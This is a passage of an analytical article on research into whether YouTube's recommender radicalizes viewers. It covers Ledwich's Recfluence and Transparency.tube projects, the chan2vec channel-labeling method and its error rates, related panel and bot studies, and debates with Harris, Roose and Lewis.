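Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used browsing records instead of comments in *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2020). They followed a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans, on YouTube and elsewhere on the web, from January 2016 to December 2019. Penn CSSLab explains in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* that a recommender that radicalizes people should make them watch more radical material on YouTube than they seek out on other sites. The team instead attributed the panel's radical viewing to "individual preferences that extend across the web as a whole" (quoted in Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, 2024). Three of the panel's four years came before YouTube's change, so the study supports Ledwich's view of the old recommender better than anything he collected himself.

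In a 2023 panel study, Chen and colleagues also found no general rabbit hole, "possibly due to changes" that YouTube made in 2019. In an earlier version, which Reason also quotes, they reported that the people who saw extremist channels were mostly a small group with high levels of gender and racial resentment. These people typically subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to anyone else. A logged-out scraper has no subscriptions, so Ledwich and Zaitsev were measuring what people outside that small group see. Their result holds up well for those viewers but does not cover the small group, which is of most concern.

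Haroon and colleagues built 100,000 simulated accounts, trained each on videos of one political leaning and recorded what YouTube recommended. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, the home pages leaned the same way as the training videos, though less strongly. Accounts at the far left and far right were the most likely to get more videos from their own side, and the effect was stronger on the right.

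Hosseinmardi's later study with counterfactual bots seems to be evidence against the idea that personalized recommendations make viewing more partisan. Her team trained logged-in bots on the histories of real people, drawn from a panel of 87,988 users between October 2021 and December 2022. The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the bots that copied real people, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video lost their partisan lean within about 30 videos, and the home page changed more slowly.

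The two results are compatible. Haroon's team found that partisans get partisan suggestions, while Hosseinmardi's team found that those suggestions are no more partisan than what the same people would pick on their own. Hosseinmardi's finding comes closest to supporting Ledwich's "deradicalizing influence," although it concerns what people watch rather than what they come to believe.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of recommendations on beliefs in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube, and controlled the recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. They found small effects on opinion, but could not rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

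Other recent work is less favorable to YouTube. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, tested simulated accounts with assigned emotional preferences and found that the recommender picked up and strengthened negative ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title about ranking systems in general, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute how platforms produce such effects. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (March 2026) looks at channels and their audiences as well as the software, and concludes that extremism is "not just algorithmically delivered." Lewis made much the same point in the 2018 report that first provoked Ledwich.

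## Transparency.tube and his case against blaming the algorithm

Ledwich kept the study's code, data and interactive chart public under the name Recfluence, and continued to add channels. In September 2020 he started a second project, Transparency.tube, a website that showed the audience size of each kind of political channel. Unlike Recfluence, which had tracked YouTube's recommendations, the new site tracked what people watched. It covered about nine times as many channels as the 2019 study.

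Transparency.tube's makers wanted to "categorize, index, and analyze" more than 7,300 of the largest English-language channels on politics and culture, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Transparency Tube* (2024). Labeling thousands of channels by hand, as in the 2019 study, would have taken too long, so Sam Clark, an independent researcher in Seattle, automated the labeling. His code produced the site's labels, as Ecosyste.ms' *chan2vec* shows. Ledwich's Recfluence code collected the data.

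### How 758 channels became thousands

Clark and Zaitsev explained the method in *Understanding YouTube Communities via Subscription-based Channel Embeddings* (2020). It relies on the fact that people who follow one channel tend to follow others like it. Clark and Zaitsev found people who had commented on a channel's recent videos and read the subscription lists of the roughly 30 percent who left them public.

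They then treated each list as a sentence and each channel as a word. Word2vec, a widely used technique for analyzing language, turns each word into a string of numbers, so that words found in similar sentences get similar numbers. Clark's version, chan2vec, does this for channels. To decide whether an unknown channel is political, the program finds the ten labeled channels with the closest numbers and calculates what share are political. For a label such as Conspiracy, it uses the closest five, and if three of them have the label, the new channel gets it too.

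Clark and Zaitsev started with 758 active channels from Recfluence as examples of political channels and 773 from Anton Laukemper as non-political examples. Laukemper later joined Ledwich and Zaitsev on the study with personalized accounts. Clark and Zaitsev found more channels through commenters' subscriptions, then repeated the process with the channels they added. After four rounds, they had found 12.6 million channels and identified about 7,200 English-language political ones missing from Ledwich's list.

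To test the program, three reviewers labeled 100 randomly chosen candidate channels. Of the channels the program had classified as political, 82 percent were political, and it had identified 85 percent of the political channels in the sample. Clark and Zaitsev estimated that they had found 78 percent of the channels that met Ledwich's criteria.

This was a problem for the 2019 study, because Ledwich and Zaitsev had found many of their channels by following YouTube's recommendations. Clark and Zaitsev pointed out that these seldom lead to small channels or to ones that come close to breaking the rules. Ledwich's list had 78 Conspiracy channels in July 2020, while the expanded list had roughly 2,700, all with more than 10,000 subscribers. Conspiracy channels drew 6.5 percent of views across all political channels, but 1.8 percent among those with over 500,000 subscribers.

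The 2019 study apparently counted recommendations for channels missing from its list as non-political, so it probably underestimated how often conspiracy channels led to one another, and therefore how much of a bubble they formed. The error may be small, though, because YouTube may rarely have recommended the missing channels.

### What a visitor could see

The site drew each channel as a bubble. Visitors could group the bubbles by political leaning or label, and list the most viewed videos of a chosen period. *Transparency Tube*, an article on the right-wing commentary site Lotus Eaters, describes what Transparency.tube showed in late October 2020, just before the US presidential election. Left-wing channels had 23 billion views over the previous year, centrist channels 20 billion and right-wing channels 19 billion. Nine of the ten most viewed videos of the past week came from Donald Trump's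 campaign.

Sorting by hours watched changed the order, putting the right first with 1.7 billion hours and the left and center at 1.5 billion each. Lotus Eaters concluded that viewers of right-wing channels spend 36 percent longer on a video. But Transparency.tube estimated the hours rather than measuring them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *transparency.tube*, it based the estimate on a video's views and the share of a video of that length that people typically watch, using figures from an older study. Two videos with the same length and number of views therefore always got the same hours, whoever watched them, so the right's lead could only mean that its popular videos were longer.

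Viewers watched White Identitarian channels for 7.8 million hours, the fewest of any label, and Mainstream News channels for 2 billion, about 256 times as many. So the white nationalist audience was small on the channels the site covered. The figures do not show how those viewers found the channels, since a view counts the same whether it came from a search, a subscription or a recommendation.

### Labels as a blacklist

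A public list that puts labels like White Identitarian on named channels can also serve as a blacklist. An advertiser could avoid every channel with that label, or YouTube could demote them all, without anyone watching a video. Ledwich had opposed censorship from the start, but his site made this kind of exclusion easier.

The risk was greater because the labels were often wrong. Clark tested them by hiding the label of one hand-labeled channel at a time and having the program predict it. Its Conspiracy labels were correct 86 percent of the time, and its White Identitarian labels 68 percent. Clark and Zaitsev estimated that 124 White Identitarian channels had between 10,000 and 500,000 subscribers. If the program had given 124 channels of that size the White Identitarian label with the same accuracy, about 40 would have been mislabeled.

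Clark and Zaitsev reported that, on 11 of 13 labels, the program agreed with the reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. This result is less impressive for rare labels. Only 32 of the 758 channels were White Identitarian, so a program that never used that label would have agreed with the reviewers about 96 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the actual program.

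In 2018 Ledwich objected when Lewis linked hosts through shared guests, yet Transparency.tube labeled most of its channels by shared audiences. Clark and Zaitsev acknowledged that this method could confuse two kinds of content that appeal to the same people. For instance, a YouTuber who argues against white nationalists might attract many of their followers and be labeled a white nationalist.

Outsiders could check the work, which was the best safeguard. Clark published his code and the error rates for each label. Ledwich offered the list of classified channels as a free download and the larger files, including video captions, at cost.

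### Who used the data

The site's best-known work was a report on false claims about the 2020 election. The *New York Times* covered it that November, and Slashdot excerpted the article in *Election Misinformation Often Evaded YouTube's Efforts To Stop It*. The project found 4,865 videos that mentioned voter fraud, with 409 million views between them. Videos supporting the claims accounted for 34 percent of those views, or more than 138 million in the week of the election.

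The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, cited the same study in December. The group's *Broken Promises* puts the number at 137 million and describes YouTube as "a powerful engine of radicalization." Ledwich had spent two years disputing that description, and a view count does not support it.

Academics reused the channel labels. *YouNICon* (Liaw, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of conspiracy videos built from the Recfluence list, which the researchers downloaded in February 2022. By then 2,365 of the list's 7,085 channels had the Conspiracy label, and 453 of those had disappeared from YouTube. Paid raters judged a sample of 2,184 videos from the remaining conspiracy channels and found a conspiracy theory in only 436 of them, or 20 percent.

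The figure may be so low for several reasons. Conspiracy channels also post ordinary videos. The judges saw only the title, description, tags and first 1,000 characters of the transcript, so they could miss a theory that came up later. Some channels may also have been mislabeled. Liaw and colleagues wrote that the labels came from agreement among three people, but Ledwich's team had labeled only 118 Conspiracy channels by hand as of October 2020, so Clark's program almost certainly labeled most of the others.

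The result also changes how to read Clark and Zaitsev's estimate that Conspiracy channels drew 6.5 percent of political views. If one in five of those channels' videos contains a conspiracy theory, and those videos are about as popular as the others, they drew only about 1.3 percent of political views.

Some of the research that later tested Ledwich's claims probably depends on his labels too. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their labels from two earlier studies that together covered over 1,100 channels. The 2019 study, with 816 channels, and the comment study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, with 349, fit that description. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), the earlier version of the panel study by Chen and colleagues, quotes Ledwich and Zaitsev's labeling rules at length. Both teams collected their own records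 of what people watched, so their main evidence is independent of Ledwich's, though their definitions of extreme content may not be.

Ledwich promoted Transparency.tube on the podcast Other Life. According to the show notes, his research "puts this theory to rest." The site's code was last updated on 18 February 2023. Recfluence was last updated on 4 March 2023, according to a May 2024 record by Ecosyste.ms. The Civic Tech Field Guide directory now lists Transparency.tube as "put to rest," and its *A Window into Culture and Politics on YouTube* (2024) indicates that the site had gone inactive by April 2025.

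### The reply to Tristan Harris

Ledwich made his broader case in an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from December 2020. Harris, a former Google employee, campaigns against technology designed to capture people's attention. He and the host agreed that reformers still needed an agenda with some chance of success.

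Ledwich mainly objected to Harris's facts. In the comments below his post, he accepted that people could "still criticize YouTube" and saw a lot of room for different views about what the company should remove or stop recommending. This was a milder position than in 2018, when he had called Lewis's demands intolerant. But he rejected the idea that YouTube's recommendations turn people into radicals.

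One reader thought that Ledwich and Harris could both be right. YouTube might recommend less extreme content than a system based on popularity alone, yet still radicalize people who would otherwise have seen none. Ledwich acknowledged that this was possible, but wrote that if users were "sure to click on radical content whenever it appeared," this should be called demand, and it was misleading to speak of a rabbit hole.

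That reply shifts from what causes radicalization to who deserves the blame. Suppose a man would click on any white nationalist video he saw but would never search for one. His watching one depends on both his interest and YouTube's recommendation, so YouTube still plays a part even if we call this demand. Ledwich's point is stronger against the idea that software can lead people with no such interest to extremism one video at a time.

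He suspected that radicalization leading to violence had other causes, including disillusionment and grooming by violent political or religious groups, but nothing he had measured could confirm this.

Ledwich saw one alternative to experiments run by YouTube, which was for the company to let an outside party supply a recommender. Researchers could then randomly assign viewers to YouTube's recommender or the outside one and compare what they watched. They could answer the reader's question directly by adding a third group with no recommendations. This is a better proposal than anything in the 2019 paper, but YouTube would have to agree to it.

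In 2019 Ledwich and Zaitsev warned that removals drive YouTubers to other platforms, and the Tech Transparency Project later found an example. In December 2020 YouTube announced that it would take down new videos alleging widespread election fraud. A channel called Reveal TV Network told its viewers that the policy might endanger one of its videos, and urged them to get its app for Roku, a streaming service. Whether removals do more harm than good depends on how many viewers follow a channel to another platform, because a channel loses much of its influence if most of them stay behind.

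Another forum user objected to the tone of Ledwich's post and pointed him to the site's writing guidelines. Ledwich replied that he had not known about them, that the post was "kind and curious given the context," and that he had downvoted the complaint. The user apologized for not noticing that Ledwich was new and welcomed his expertise. Ledwich often wrote to provoke. He billed one of his Medium articles as an "authoritative saucy story," and his tweets about the 2019 study had already claimed more than its evidence supported.

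### The debate with Roose

Ledwich and Roose debated for an hour on Big Technology Podcast, in an episode released on 6 January 2021. According to the host's notes, Ledwich's position was that YouTube's ability to radicalize people was a myth. This is a stronger claim than the one he defended on the forum.

Roose's original article was also more cautious than the argument about it suggests. In the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that YouTube "may have played a role" in Cain's turn to the far right. He pointed to a disillusioned young man, a group of reactionaries skilled at using the internet, and "a powerful algorithm that learns to connect the two." Ledwich's list of causes began with disillusionment. They disagreed mainly about how much the algorithm contributed.

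Cain's history of more than 12,000 videos and more than 2,500 searches has some bearing on that. Searches are evidence of demand because they show what a person went looking for. A researcher could separate the political searches from the rest and check whether they came before or after the related recommendations. That could reveal something about whether the searches led to the recommendations or the reverse, though only for Cain.

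### Supply, demand and Lewis's objection

The political scientists Munger and Phillips had developed the argument from demand more fully than Ledwich did. In their account, many people already wanted far-right ideas that newspapers and television did not offer, and YouTube made it cheap for anyone with a camera to supply them. The audience would grow with the supply, even if the recommender had no political effect.

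Munger later extended the argument using fifteen years of YouTube data. The site shows creators how many views, likes and comments each video gets. Creators make more of whatever does well, their audiences respond, and each pushes the other toward extremes. This supports Ledwich's view that critics pay too much attention to recommendations. But it also means that YouTube partly creates the demand, so demand does not absolve the company.

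Lewis came to a similar conclusion from the opposite political side. In her view, YouTube would spread far-right propaganda even without a recommender, because it hosts the videos and gives their makers an audience that comes to trust them. She discussed this in "How YouTube Normalizes Right-Wing Extremism", an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. If she is right, Ledwich's findings about recommendations could all be correct and YouTube would still have a serious problem.

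Ledwich's counts of views are more relevant to Lewis's argument than his counts of recommendations, but they vary greatly by channel label. Clark and Zaitsev estimated that White Identitarian channels drew 0.3 percent of political views, or about 230 million a year. Anti-SJW channels, the closest match to the network Lewis described in 2018, drew 14.8 percent. Lewis thought the hosts in that network helped make the far right respectable, while Ledwich thought several of them were a moderating influence.
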